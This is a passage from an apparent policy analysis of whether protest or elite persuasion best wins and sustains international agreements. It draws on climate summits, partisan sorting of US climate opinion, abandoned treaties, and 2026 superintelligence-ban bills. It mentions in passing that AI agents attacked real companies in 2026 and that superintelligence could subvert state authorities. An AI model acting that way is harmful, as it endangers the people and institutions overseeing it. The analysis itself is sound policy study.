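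Negotiators also shaped the Paris text with American domestic politics in mind. The final draft said that rich countries "shall" cut their total emissions. The US delegation objected, since a legal duty might have required the Senate's approval, and the word was changed to "should". Obama could then join by executive agreement, though the United States has since left twice under Trump. In two-level game terms, the Americans changed the deal to avoid a Senate vote they would have lost, because the marches had not won over enough senators.

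### How much credit protest deserves

A better argument for campaigners than the one about timing is that protest changes what a few governments are prepared to offer, and that others then respond to those offers. In 2011, for example, police arrested more than 1,200 people at sit-ins outside the White House against the Keystone XL pipeline, a project few Americans had heard of. Obama rejected it in November 2015, three weeks before the Paris summit, and said that approving it would have undercut America's leadership on climate. Protesters had turned an obscure permit into a test of a president's credibility abroad. Germany's stronger target and Britain's net zero law fit the same argument, although both also had other causes.

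People who favour quiet persuasion can reply that the protests did not decide the terms of the agreements. Five leaders wrote the Copenhagen accord, two governments laid the groundwork for Paris, and a last-minute objection weakened Glasgow's coal clause while campaigners stood outside. The goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, probably the most demanding line in the Paris Agreement, came from the governments of small island states and other vulnerable countries, which had pushed for it for years.

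Both arguments can be right because they concern different stages. Protest probably raised the ambition of a few rich democracies, though nobody has measured by how much. There is no good evidence that it changed the bargain between governments at any of the three summits.

Protest may also have less influence on AI agreements than the climate record suggests. A country can raise its climate pledge on its own, so pressure on one government can change an international commitment directly. A ban on superintelligence needs both the United States and China, so a march in London can't strengthen it by changing British policy alone. An AI agreement modelled on Paris, in which each country published and updated its own safety commitments, would give national movements more opportunities to press their governments for stronger ones, but it would also let the least willing country promise very little.

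### What data would settle it

To test whether protest changed countries' pledges, researchers would need to compare protester numbers across many countries with the changes between each country's successive pledges. There are now three rounds of pledges, because governments had to submit new targets for 2035 during 2025. Green European Journal describes how the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, the energy crisis and the rise of the far right drew people and attention away from the climate movement after 2019. If protest led governments to make stronger pledges, countries whose movements shrank most should have strengthened theirs less in the latest round than similar countries whose movements held up. Phone data like Fabel and colleagues' would give better counts than organisers' claims, and rain on strike days could again help to show whether protest caused the differences.

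A comparison across countries would have a small sample, because the EU counts as one case and dozens of the remaining countries allow no real protest. A modest effect could easily escape notice. *Participation, Cooperation and Conflict in UN Climate Negotiations*, a dataset on how countries behave in the talks themselves, could show whether a delegation became more cooperative after large protests at home.

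As with the Bletchley summit, internal records would be better evidence than any correlation. Britain normally releases cabinet papers after 20 years, so historians will have to wait until about 2040 to see whether ministers cited the school strikes as a reason for the offer they took to Glasgow.

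## Whether public campaigns sort an issue by party

Partisan sorting happens when supporters of rival parties come to hold opposite views on an issue that did not previously divide them. People who favour quiet persuasion fear that a mass movement would do this to AI, and American climate politics is an obvious warning. But researchers who have studied how Americans split over climate change mostly blame politicians rather than protesters, and voters had already divided by party by the time of the 2019 school strikes.

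### How the same 60 per cent can pass or sink a treaty

Suppose that 60 per cent of Americans support an AI treaty, and that the country and the Senate are split evenly between Party A and Party B. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that each senator votes the way most of their party's voters in their state want, because those voters choose the party's candidate at the next election.

If the issue is not sorted by party, 60 per cent of each party's voters support the treaty. Support varies by state, so perhaps 40 of the 50 senators in each party have a majority of voters behind a yes vote. The treaty gets 80 votes and passes.

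If the issue has sorted by party, 80 per cent of Party A's voters support the treaty and only 40 per cent of Party B's do. All 50 of Party A's senators vote for it, as do perhaps 10 of Party B's senators, from states where their own voters are unusually favourable. The treaty gets 60 votes, seven short of the 67 it needs. Overall public support is 60 per cent whether or not the issue has sorted, so a campaigner who looks only at that figure would not notice the change.

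Sorting an issue by party harms campaigns for an American treaty more than campaigns for other demands. Sixty votes are enough to end debate in the Senate and pass an ordinary law, and a party whose voters are 80 per cent in favour has a strong reason to try to pass one. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons needs hardly any opposition votes to ratify a treaty, so sorting would do British campaigners little harm until the government changed hands.

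### Three groups voters might be reacting to

Voters may adopt their own party's position. Few people have time to study AI, so they base their views on elite cues, which are signals from politicians or public figures they trust. If Republican leaders call a treaty a surrender to China, many Republicans will oppose it without reading about it.

Voters may also be reacting against the other party. A Republican with no opinion about AI may decide that a ban is a bad idea once a prominent Democrat demands one, even if Republican leaders have said nothing.

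Or they may dislike the campaigners themselves, because of how they dress, their other beliefs or the roads they block. Protest is directly to blame only in this last case. The remedies also differ. A campaign can change its own behaviour and try to recruit politicians from both parties, but it can't stop an unpopular politician from endorsing it.

### How Americans divided over climate change

In 1997 Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answer when Gallup asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun. That autumn President Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty under which rich countries would cut their greenhouse gas emissions. *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming* (Krosnick and Visser, 1998) dates the start of the debate to a White House conference on 6 October. Hundreds of news stories followed, along with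 advertisements from businesses and advocacy groups.

*The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports national surveys taken immediately before and after the campaign. Most Americans believed in global warming and wanted action both times. However, *American Opinion on Global Warming* (Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook, 1998) had reported that opinion became more politicised over the same period of about three months.

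The gap then grew for two decades. The 2017 figures in the table come from Norman's *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming*.

| Gallup question | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 1997 | 47% | 46% |
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 2008 | 41% | 76% |
| Worry "a great deal" about global warming | 2017 | 18% | 66% |

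Most of the change by 2008 came from Democrats, who became 30 points more likely to say that warming had begun, while Republicans became only 6 points less likely. But in the same polls, the share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose from 34 to 59 per cent. Sorting therefore doesn't require overall support to fall, and a campaign can persuade the country as a whole while losing one of the parties it needs. In 2016, according to Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Is Becoming a More Polarizing Topic*, 65 per cent of Americans believed that human activity was warming the planet, up from 50 per cent in 2010, yet the researchers it quotes found that the parties had moved further apart since 2008.

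### Why researchers blame politicians

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but no more or less likely to doubt evolution. He concluded that conservatives had learned their doubts about climate change largely from political leaders, while their doubts about evolution came from elsewhere.

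Tesler found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. He also found that the United States was the only country where political interest predicted both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. The results of his survey experiment suggested that Americans would doubt climate science less if more Republicans in Congress accepted it.

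AI looks more like climate change in the 1990s than like evolution. It is new and technical, and few people grew up with a family or church position on it. If Tesler is right, voters are still open to persuasion on AI, but politicians could also divide them quickly.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, examined which politicians divided the public over climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and compared it with how often each party's politicians appeared in climate news. Messages from Democrats were more closely linked with changes in scepticism than messages from Republicans. In a later experiment on 3,000 Americans, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more sceptical of it.

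*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, their plainer account for the Breakthrough Institute, explains why Democrats might have mattered more. At times, more than half of climate news stories mentioned Democratic politicians, and at least 90 per cent of those politicians' messages supported climate science or action. Republicans appeared less and less, and their messages were mixed. While George W. Bush was president, fewer than 20 per cent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. A Republican watching the news would therefore have had a much clearer idea of what Democrats thought than of what his own party thought.

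Al Gore, Clinton's vice president and the Democrats' presidential candidate in 2000, is their main example. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and in 2007 he featured in more than half of Fox News's climate stories. Three-quarters of Republicans already disliked him.

The polls show that Democratic messages and Republican scepticism moved together, and that the messages tended to come first. But politicians also speak up more when an issue is already becoming a fight, so the messages may not have caused the scepticism. The experiment shows that a reaction against the other party is possible, though an online survey can't show how long it lasts. Some of the blame may also lie outside the news that Merkley and Stecula counted, since their figures are for newspapers and television. Gallup's own analysis stresses conservative commentators such as the radio host Rush Limbaugh,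 who began attacking the evidence for warming in the 1990s.

### How much of the blame belongs to protesters

Large climate marches came too late to have started the partisan split over climate change in the United States. By 2008, Democrats and Republicans were already 35 points apart on whether global warming had begun. That was six years before the People's Climate March in New York and a decade before Greta Thunberg's first strike. President Clinton's campaign for the Kyoto Protocol and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came earlier, and politicians led both of these efforts to win over the public.

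Protest may still help sort an issue by party indirectly. Merkley and Stecula argue that there is often a trade-off between salience and politicisation, because an issue that attracts attention also attracts politicians, who then take opposite sides. A study reported in Discover's *Politicos Steer the Climate Debate* found that politicians' polarised positions had the biggest influence on how threatened Americans felt by climate change. Advocacy groups also had some effect, partly because the news covered what they said. A movement that makes AI salient will therefore probably attract politicians, and it will have little say over which ones.

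In July 1997, however, when Republican and Democratic voters still agreed about warming, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol set no emission limits for developing countries, and Clinton never submitted it for ratification. Avoiding a party split makes a two-thirds vote possible, but senators from both parties can still dislike the terms. They would probably also oppose an AI treaty that bound American companies more tightly than Chinese ones.

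### What Republicans and Democrats have told pollsters about AI

By 2025, American opinion on AI had not sorted by party as climate opinion had. The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2025 Pew also asked how far people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Gallup asked that year whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

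| Answer | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 2025 | 79% | 88% |
| At least some trust in the US to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 2025 | 54% | 36% |

Equal concern in both parties is good news for treaty campaigners, but it may not last. Democrats' concern rose by 20 points in four years and Republicans' by 5, so the parties may stay level or Democrats may become the more worried party. The rise among Democrats is consistent with a reaction to Trump's return to office and embrace of the industry, but also with a reaction to ChatGPT, which appeared between the two polls.

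The question on trust already shows a clear partisan gap, in the direction one would expect under a Republican president. This suggests that the parties could both still fear AI but disagree over who should deal with it. Such a disagreement could prevent a treaty, which requires voters to trust a government to negotiate with China and verify its compliance.

None of these questions mentions a treaty, and all of them were asked before AI agents attacked real companies in 2026 and politicians proposed banning superintelligence. The NBC News poll on AI that Transformer reported in April 2026 gave a single figure for all voters, which could reflect two parties equally hostile to AI or one that had become much angrier than the other.

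Researchers don't appear to have published an experiment like Merkley and Stecula's for an AI treaty, though one would be easy to run. Everyone would read the same description of a treaty, but one group would learn that Bernie Sanders supported it, another that Steve Bannon did, and a third would see no name. If Republicans in the Sanders group supported the treaty much less than Republicans in the third group, the treaty would be vulnerable to sorting by party, even if current polls showed broad support.

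### The coalition from Bannon to Sanders

Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Bannon have opposed data centres for similar reasons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as part of a realignment that doesn't follow the usual left–right division. Both the left and the right also contributed to the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws. AI safety's reputation in Washington is confused too. Transformer reports that a former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley saw effective altruists, who fund much of the field, as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil". That reputation makes it harder to get access to policymakers, but it doesn't give voters of either party an obvious cue.

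Leicht argues that opposing something together is easier than proposing something together. Bannon, who is on the right, signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and by September 2026 a politician from the left was ready to turn its demand into a bill.

On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that the bill would do four main things:

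- ban the development and deployment of superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules in place
- create a cabinet-level agency that would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence
- make it American policy to seek international agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere

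Sanders's proposal is the closest American legislation has come to the treaty campaigners' main demand. But Sanders's politics are a problem for it, as Gore's were for his film. Sanders is one of the best-known figures on the American left, and he and Casar say they want to stop "AI oligarchs". The phrase may appeal to some of Bannon's listeners, who also distrust large technology companies, but most Republicans would see it as coming from a socialist.

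The bill is easier to attack because of how it defines superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Most campaigners use the word only for AI that exceeds people at nearly everything. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. An opponent could therefore tell voters that Sanders wanted to ban a product they already used, and the bill's wording would partly support the claim.

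### The British bill

Five days later Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the British Parliament. The bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses to the state. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the ban would apply to systems that could seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or disable the authorities. The bill would create new criminal offences to enforce the ban.

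Sobel told MPs that Britain needed to "take back control" if it was to be truly sovereign. Conservative voters will recognise the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. He presented superintelligence as a rogue power inside British data centres, and the passages that Pinsent Masons quotes do not mention oligarchs. Sobel and Sanders wanted much the same ban, but Sobel argued for it in language that conservatives could also use.

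He also had supporters from other parties. The names on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale, Labour's Anneliese Dodds and Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. This is good evidence that British politicians have not divided by party on the issue. It is weaker evidence about British voters, most of whom have probably never heard a politician of any party discuss superintelligence.

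The Labour government refused to back the Labour MP's bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the same day that the government was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The main disagreement in Britain was therefore between ministers and backbenchers, and it divided the governing party.

### The White House and the parties after the midterms

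About two weeks after the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Trump repeated in Shenzhen that he would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI. Republican voters who follow his lead now have a clear cue against the kind of treaty Sanders wants. They also have a cue in favour of a narrow limit, because the Treasury Secretary announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Republicans may therefore come to accept red lines for weapons but reject a ban on superintelligence. A single survey question about "AI regulation" could hide a party split over that ban, which is the agreement campaigners care about most.

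Neither party is united. Pinsent Masons judged in September that the Sanders bill was unlikely to advance because it conflicted with the agenda of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. Yet Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have broken with the industry over state laws, and Bannon still has his audience. Two progressive sponsors do not commit the Democratic Party, many of whose members want American companies to stay ahead of China. Politicians have begun to take positions on superintelligence, but voters would still struggle to name either party's position on a treaty.

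A Republican co-sponsor would do more to keep the issue from sorting by party than many more Democratic ones. Merkley and Stecula recommend finding messengers the sceptical party already trusts, and cite evidence that Republicans doubt climate change less when they hear Republican politicians accept it. They also point to a 2019 study of Mark Lynas, a campaigner against genetically modified crops who changed his mind. People who heard his old argument and then his new one changed their views more than people who heard only the science. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, has a similar story with no party attached, which may be one reason his warning spread so widely.

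### Whether quiet persuasion sorts opinion too

Supporters of public pressure can fairly reply that quiet persuasion also produces partisan policies when one administration adopts them. Biden's executive order on AI came largely from briefings and expert advice, without a mass movement, but it still became a party issue because he had signed it. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump did so.

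Vaccines are another example of how politicians can sort an issue by party, if they find it useful, without any help from a movement. A few years ago, Merkley and Stecula cited vaccines as a scientific subject that had kept support in both parties and that campaigners should take care not to politicise. American voters have since divided over vaccines too, though nobody had marched for vaccination on the scale of the climate strikes.

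But Biden's order fared differently from climate policy in one respect that favours the insiders. Republican politicians turned against the order, but Republican voters in 2025 were still as worried about AI as Democrats and still wanted safety rules. A future Republican president could return to the subject without fighting his own supporters, which no Republican president has been able to do on climate since Gore and Kyoto. Low attention also seems to help on climate itself. Merkley and Stecula cite surveys that found wide agreement on climate policy between the parties' state and local politicians, who get little national television coverage.

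Which president adopts an AI treaty probably matters more than whether insiders or marchers persuaded him. In the invented case above, 80 per cent of Party A and 40 per cent of Party B support a treaty. If a president from Party A champions it, support might rise to 85 per cent in his own party and fall to 30 per cent in Party B. If a president from Party B does, support might fall to 70 per cent in Party A and rise to 60 per cent in Party B, leaving a majority of both parties in favour. Reagan's treaty on medium-range missiles passed the Senate easily partly because Republicans found it hard to call him weak on Moscow and Democrats already wanted arms control.

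That gives advocates in the United States a reason to direct scarce effort at Republicans, in private and in public. It also makes Trump's opposition more damaging than the same words from a Democrat, because he is best placed to persuade reluctant voters.

### What would show that AI had sorted

Pollsters would need to repeat the same questions every few months and publish the answers by party. They should ask separately about the danger of AI, national rules, a treaty with China and a ban on superintelligence, because the parties may divide over one but not the others. For a treaty campaign, the most useful warning sign is support falling below half in the less favourable party, since its senators would then have to defy their own voters to ratify the treaty.

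Ordinary polls are too small to detect a widening party gap early. A survey of 1,000 people might include 350 Republicans and 350 Democrats, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points on the gap between them and about 10 points on a change in that gap from one poll to the next. With 2,000 people from each party, the margin on the gap falls to about 3 points. Pollsters should also interview some of the same people repeatedly. A gap can widen because Republicans change their minds about AI or because people who fear AI leave the Republican Party, and pollsters can't tell which happened if they draw a fresh sample each time.

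Tesler's work suggests that if voters are taking cues from politicians, the people who follow politics most closely should divide first. Attentive Republicans should become less worried about AI than Republicans who ignore the news, and attentive Democrats more worried than other Democrats. If protests are causing the divide instead, the gap between the parties should widen more in cities that have had large or disruptive marches, even in weeks when politicians say nothing about AI.

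## Whether agreements made by elites last without public support

Advocates of public pressure often say that an agreement officials negotiate quietly is easily undone, because few voters know it exists and the next president can cancel it without political consequences. Transformer called insiders' gains on AI fragile for roughly this reason.

The best-known agreements that the United States has abandoned mostly suggest that public support does not protect an agreement, at least when the supporters belong to the party out of power. This counts against the claim that agreements made by elites need public support to last.

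### Six agreements that the United States abandoned

Four of the six agreements never took effect for the United States, so they failed at ratification. The other two, the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement, were in force when a president withdrew the United States from them.

The Senate came closest to approving US membership of the League of Nations on 19 March 1920. Senators voted 49 to 35 for the Versailles Treaty with reservations attached, which would have brought the United States into the League, but this was seven votes short of two-thirds. Of the 35 who voted against, 23 were Democrats, most of them following President Wilson's instruction to reject the reservations. Modern polling did not exist, but when the magazine *Literary Digest* asked 1,377 newspaper editors about the League in April 1919, 718 favoured joining, 478 favoured joining with conditions and 181 were opposed.

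President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to set the treaty aside, and it never reached a vote. Most Americans supported the idea of an arms agreement with Moscow, but support for SALT II was much weaker and fell during 1979.

The Kyoto Protocol had public support but little support in the Senate, which had opposed its main terms in advance in a 95–0 resolution. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. An ABC News poll the next month found that about six in ten Americans wanted the United States to join.

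The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, is the closest example of a quiet elite bargain. Negotiators kept the drafts secret from the public but showed them to approved advisers, most of whom came from industry. In 2015 Congress agreed, mainly with Republican votes, to hold a yes-or-no vote on the finished text. Then both main candidates in the 2016 presidential election opposed the agreement, Congress never voted on it, and Trump withdrew in his first week as president. In autumn 2016, about 70 per cent of Americans said in a Politico and Harvard poll that they had heard or read nothing about the agreement.

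Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Obama treated the deal as a political commitment, so it could take effect without a vote in Congress. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. In the Senate, 58 members were ready to reject it, two short of the number needed to end debate. Pew found in September 2015 that 21 per cent of Americans approved of the deal and 49 per cent disapproved. Opinion had changed by May 2018, when Trump withdrew from the deal, and 63 per cent of Americans told CNN that the country should stay in.

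The Paris Agreement is the most important of the six for campaigners, because it had everything a campaign can provide except Republican support. Trump announced the first withdrawal on 1 June 2017. A Washington Post and ABC News poll that month found that 59 per cent of Americans opposed leaving and 28 per cent supported it, but 67 per cent of Republicans supported it. When Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, an AP-NORC poll found about half of Americans opposed and about two in ten in favour.

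| Agreement | What the United States did | Public majority in favour | Support from both parties | Approval by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Senate voted it down in 1920 | Probably, with reservations | Yes, but they disagreed about reservations | No |
| SALT II | Carter set it aside in 1980 | Doubtful by late 1979 | Each party was divided | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | Bush rejected it in 2001 | Yes | No, senators in both objected to its terms | No |
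| Iran nuclear deal | Trump left in 2018 | Not in 2015, but yes by 2018 | No, Republicans opposed it | No |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | Trump withdrew in 2017 | Unclear, as few had heard of it | Both were divided | No |
| Paris Agreement | Trump left in 2020 and 2026 | Yes in 2017, about half in 2025 | No, most Republicans wanted to leave | No |

The last column is partly circular, since an agreement that fails at ratification has by definition not won approval. It is more informative about the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement. Each took effect without a vote of approval, one political party opposed each, and most Americans wanted to keep each when Trump first withdrew from it.

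All six agreements had drawn public attention by the time they failed. The Iran deal began with secret talks and the trade agreement with secret drafts, but both later became subjects of campaign speeches. It would be more accurate for the campaigners to claim that an agreement is in danger when one party can win votes by attacking it and no law prevents a government from abandoning it.

Presidents have withdrawn even from treaties that the Senate approved overwhelmingly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, passed by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. Reagan's treaty on medium-range missiles passed almost as easily, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019. Scientists and some suburban residents had opposed missile defence sites in the late 1960s, but the first treaty had no movement behind it comparable to the freeze movement.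 It still lasted 30 years, while the second lasted 31.

### What a president pays for a treaty

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz examine why presidents with a reputation for toughness get arms control treaties through the Senate so easily. They treat Carter's failure with SALT II as a case in which he nearly won the Senate's support in exchange for concessions.

The answer depends on what senators can infer from a president's signature. Most senators know much less than the president about whether the other side will cheat. A hawkish president, who puts military strength first, would sign only if the deal were safe, so his signature is reassuring. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other side kept its own, so senators learn little from his signature. He needs a hawkish expert in the Senate to vouch for the treaty, and that expert can demand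 something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can believe the endorsement even when they know what the expert got for it, since a hawk would not give it if the treaty and the extra spending together left the country weaker.

To get the SALT II treaty through the Senate, Carter sought the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia whom colleagues trusted on defence. Senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter that most senators had no time to master the subject, so "you look around for somebody you can trust." Madeleine Albright, then on the White House staff, estimated in November 1978 that the administration needed to win 20 of 24 undecided senators. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. On 12 December 1979 Carter announced about 4 per cent. A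 Senate committee had already backed the treaty by 9 votes to 6. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and after that almost no concession would have been enough. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the episode whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted that August.

Richard Nixon had committed far less money to win approval for the first SALT agreements in 1972, mostly for weapons he wanted anyway. The same contrast appeared after the Cold War. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia without a vote against. It approved Obama's similar New START treaty in 2010 by 71 to 26, six votes more than needed, after he had promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons. Just before that vote, 83 per cent of Americans told Pew they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

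New START is some evidence that a treaty can survive without an attentive public. Donald Trump disliked it, but it outlasted his first term, and Joe Biden extended it in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Four case studies can't prove a general rule, and the model leaves out voters. It also explains only how treaties are approved, not whether they last. Both treaties that passed easily under Nixon and Reagan ended under later Republican presidents. The reputation that makes a hawk believable when he signs a treaty probably also protects him if he withdraws from one.

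By this logic, a Democratic president who signed an AI treaty would have to make large concessions to hawks, which could defeat the treaty's purpose. The natural concession would be more funding for military AI outside the treaty. That might be tolerable if the treaty limited only the size of civilian training runs, but it would make little sense alongside a ban on superintelligence. More encouragingly, the theory suggests that a few senators whom others trust on AI could deliver many votes, and private briefings are a sensible way to find them.

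### How long agreements usually last

Well-known failures don't show how often agreements made with little public attention fail, because nobody lists the ones that survived. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) comes closer to measuring this. It tracks 7,966 international agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, using the State Department's annual list of those still in force. It compares treaties with congressional-executive agreements, which need only a simple majority in each chamber of Congress and often rest on a law passed beforehand.

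Nyarko found that treaties last longer than comparable executive agreements, even after he controlled for differences such as which president was in office. The method comes from medicine, where researchers measure the share of patients still alive after each year. Small yearly differences add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of surviving treaties and 4 per cent of surviving executive agreements lapse each year. After 30 years, about 55 per cent of the treaties and about 29 per cent of the executive agreements would remain.

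One scholar takes the fact that US treaties last longer than executive agreements as a sign that a treaty is a more serious promise. Koremenos (2019), a political scientist who studies how agreements are designed, points out that how long an agreement lasts is only a proxy for how serious it is. An agreement can stay listed as in force for decades while both sides ignore it, or end early because it has done its job. Presidents also choose the form, and they may choose a treaty when they already expect the arrangement to last. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued in 2008 that treaties should be the less durable form, since a president acting alone should find it harder to leave an agreement that Congress has made law.

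The study also doesn't cover newer arrangements such as the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal, which, as Nyarko notes, fit none of the usual American categories. An AI agreement would probably resemble these if a president wanted to avoid Congress.

Governments rarely leave international organisations. For *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) searched news archives and found 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022, or between three and four a year across 534 organisations. The number has not risen in recent years. They estimate that governments carry out only about one in ten threats to leave, because the threat is often a way of bargaining. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. The United States won lower costs and stayed.

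In statistical tests, countries were more likely to leave international organisations when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and their power was declining. Populist and nationalist governments were not consistently more likely to leave, though other researchers find an effect of nationalism. About half of the countries that left eventually rejoined. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, twice and returned twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

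One member's departure does not usually end an international organisation. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that there is a general link between withdrawals and an organisation's death, although a founding member's exit does raise the risk. After the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the remaining eleven countries suspended 22 provisions, most of which the US government had wanted, and brought the revised agreement into force in 2018. Losing the United States or China would do much more damage to an AI agreement.

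These averages describe organisations with a secretariat and regular meetings, most of which do uncontroversial work, so they are weak evidence about a bare promise between two leaders. The American plan of January 2026 to leave 66 international bodies included only a handful of the roughly 90 formal organisations to which the country belongs. But it did include the UN climate convention of 1992, which the Senate had approved.

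### When an agreement becomes a mass issue

*Politicizing International Cooperation* (De Vries, Hobolt and Walter, 2021) names three conditions that shape whether international cooperation becomes a subject of mass politics. The public has to disagree about it, a politician or activist has to see an advantage in campaigning on it, and the political system has to offer an opening, such as an election or a referendum.

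The Trans-Pacific Partnership met all three conditions in 2016: voters in industrial states already disliked earlier trade deals, Trump and Sanders campaigned on that dislike, and the primaries gave them a national audience. The Universal Postal Union barely meets the first two. Hardly anyone has a view on international postage, so the 2018 dispute stayed among officials.

On their account, politicisation can strengthen cooperation as well as weaken it. Britain's long and difficult exit from the EU probably did both, since the EU lost a member but Marine Le Pen's party in France afterwards stopped asking to leave the euro. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK points to the British abolitionists, who combined parliamentary lobbying with mass support and won a law against the slave trade in 1807, after a campaign that began in 1787. No later government tried to bring the trade back.

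Many agreements have lasted without public support. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link for emergencies, known as the hotline, which still exists. In 1972 their navies agreed to stop dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. This was an executive agreement with no Senate vote, and it has outlasted the Soviet Union. Officers from both sides met regularly to discuss complaints, away from the press. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, began as a secret meeting in London in 1975 and has never had a treaty.

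None of these agreements requires a government to give up much. Neither navy wanted a collision, no large company lost money, and no politician could win an election by opposing accident prevention at sea. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer required more and has also lasted, but it had a higher public profile and gave industry time to adapt.

A channel for reporting AI incidents could be as durable as the naval agreement without a mass movement behind it. A ban on superintelligence would be less likely to avoid political dispute, because companies would lose a great deal and each side would suspect the other of cheating. Two of the three conditions for such a dispute are already in place. Bannon, Sanders and Trump have all made AI a campaign issue, and the 2028 primaries will give politicians an opportunity to contest a ban. So far the public has been less divided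 than politicians, though it has hardly been asked about the treaty itself.

### The repeal of the AI order

Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, without a vote, a notice period or much public reaction. Its aims were popular with voters in both parties, but no law protected it.

The part that survived was the AI Safety Institute, an organisation the Commerce Department had set up to test models. It had staff and working relationships with the companies. It lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

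The EU's AI Act shows that a legislature's approval makes a law harder to undo. Its opponents had to pass amendments through the EU's institutions because they could not cancel it with a signature, and the amendments took effect only in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act remains law, though the delay is a significant retreat.

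Congress could have given Biden's AI rules similar protection but did not try very hard. Advocates of quiet persuasion can fairly say that an executive order was the most they could get in 2023. The order also gave agencies and companies a year of practice at reporting and testing.

### The refusal to sign in Paris

The AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 ended with a statement in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China, India and France, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

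Some campaigners overstate the case when they cite the US and British refusal to sign the 2025 Paris summit statement as a collapse of the consensus reached at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. The Bletchley declaration set no limits to break, and neither government renounced it. Many safety advocates also disliked the Paris text because it said so little about catastrophic risk, and a government concerned about that risk might have had reason to refuse.

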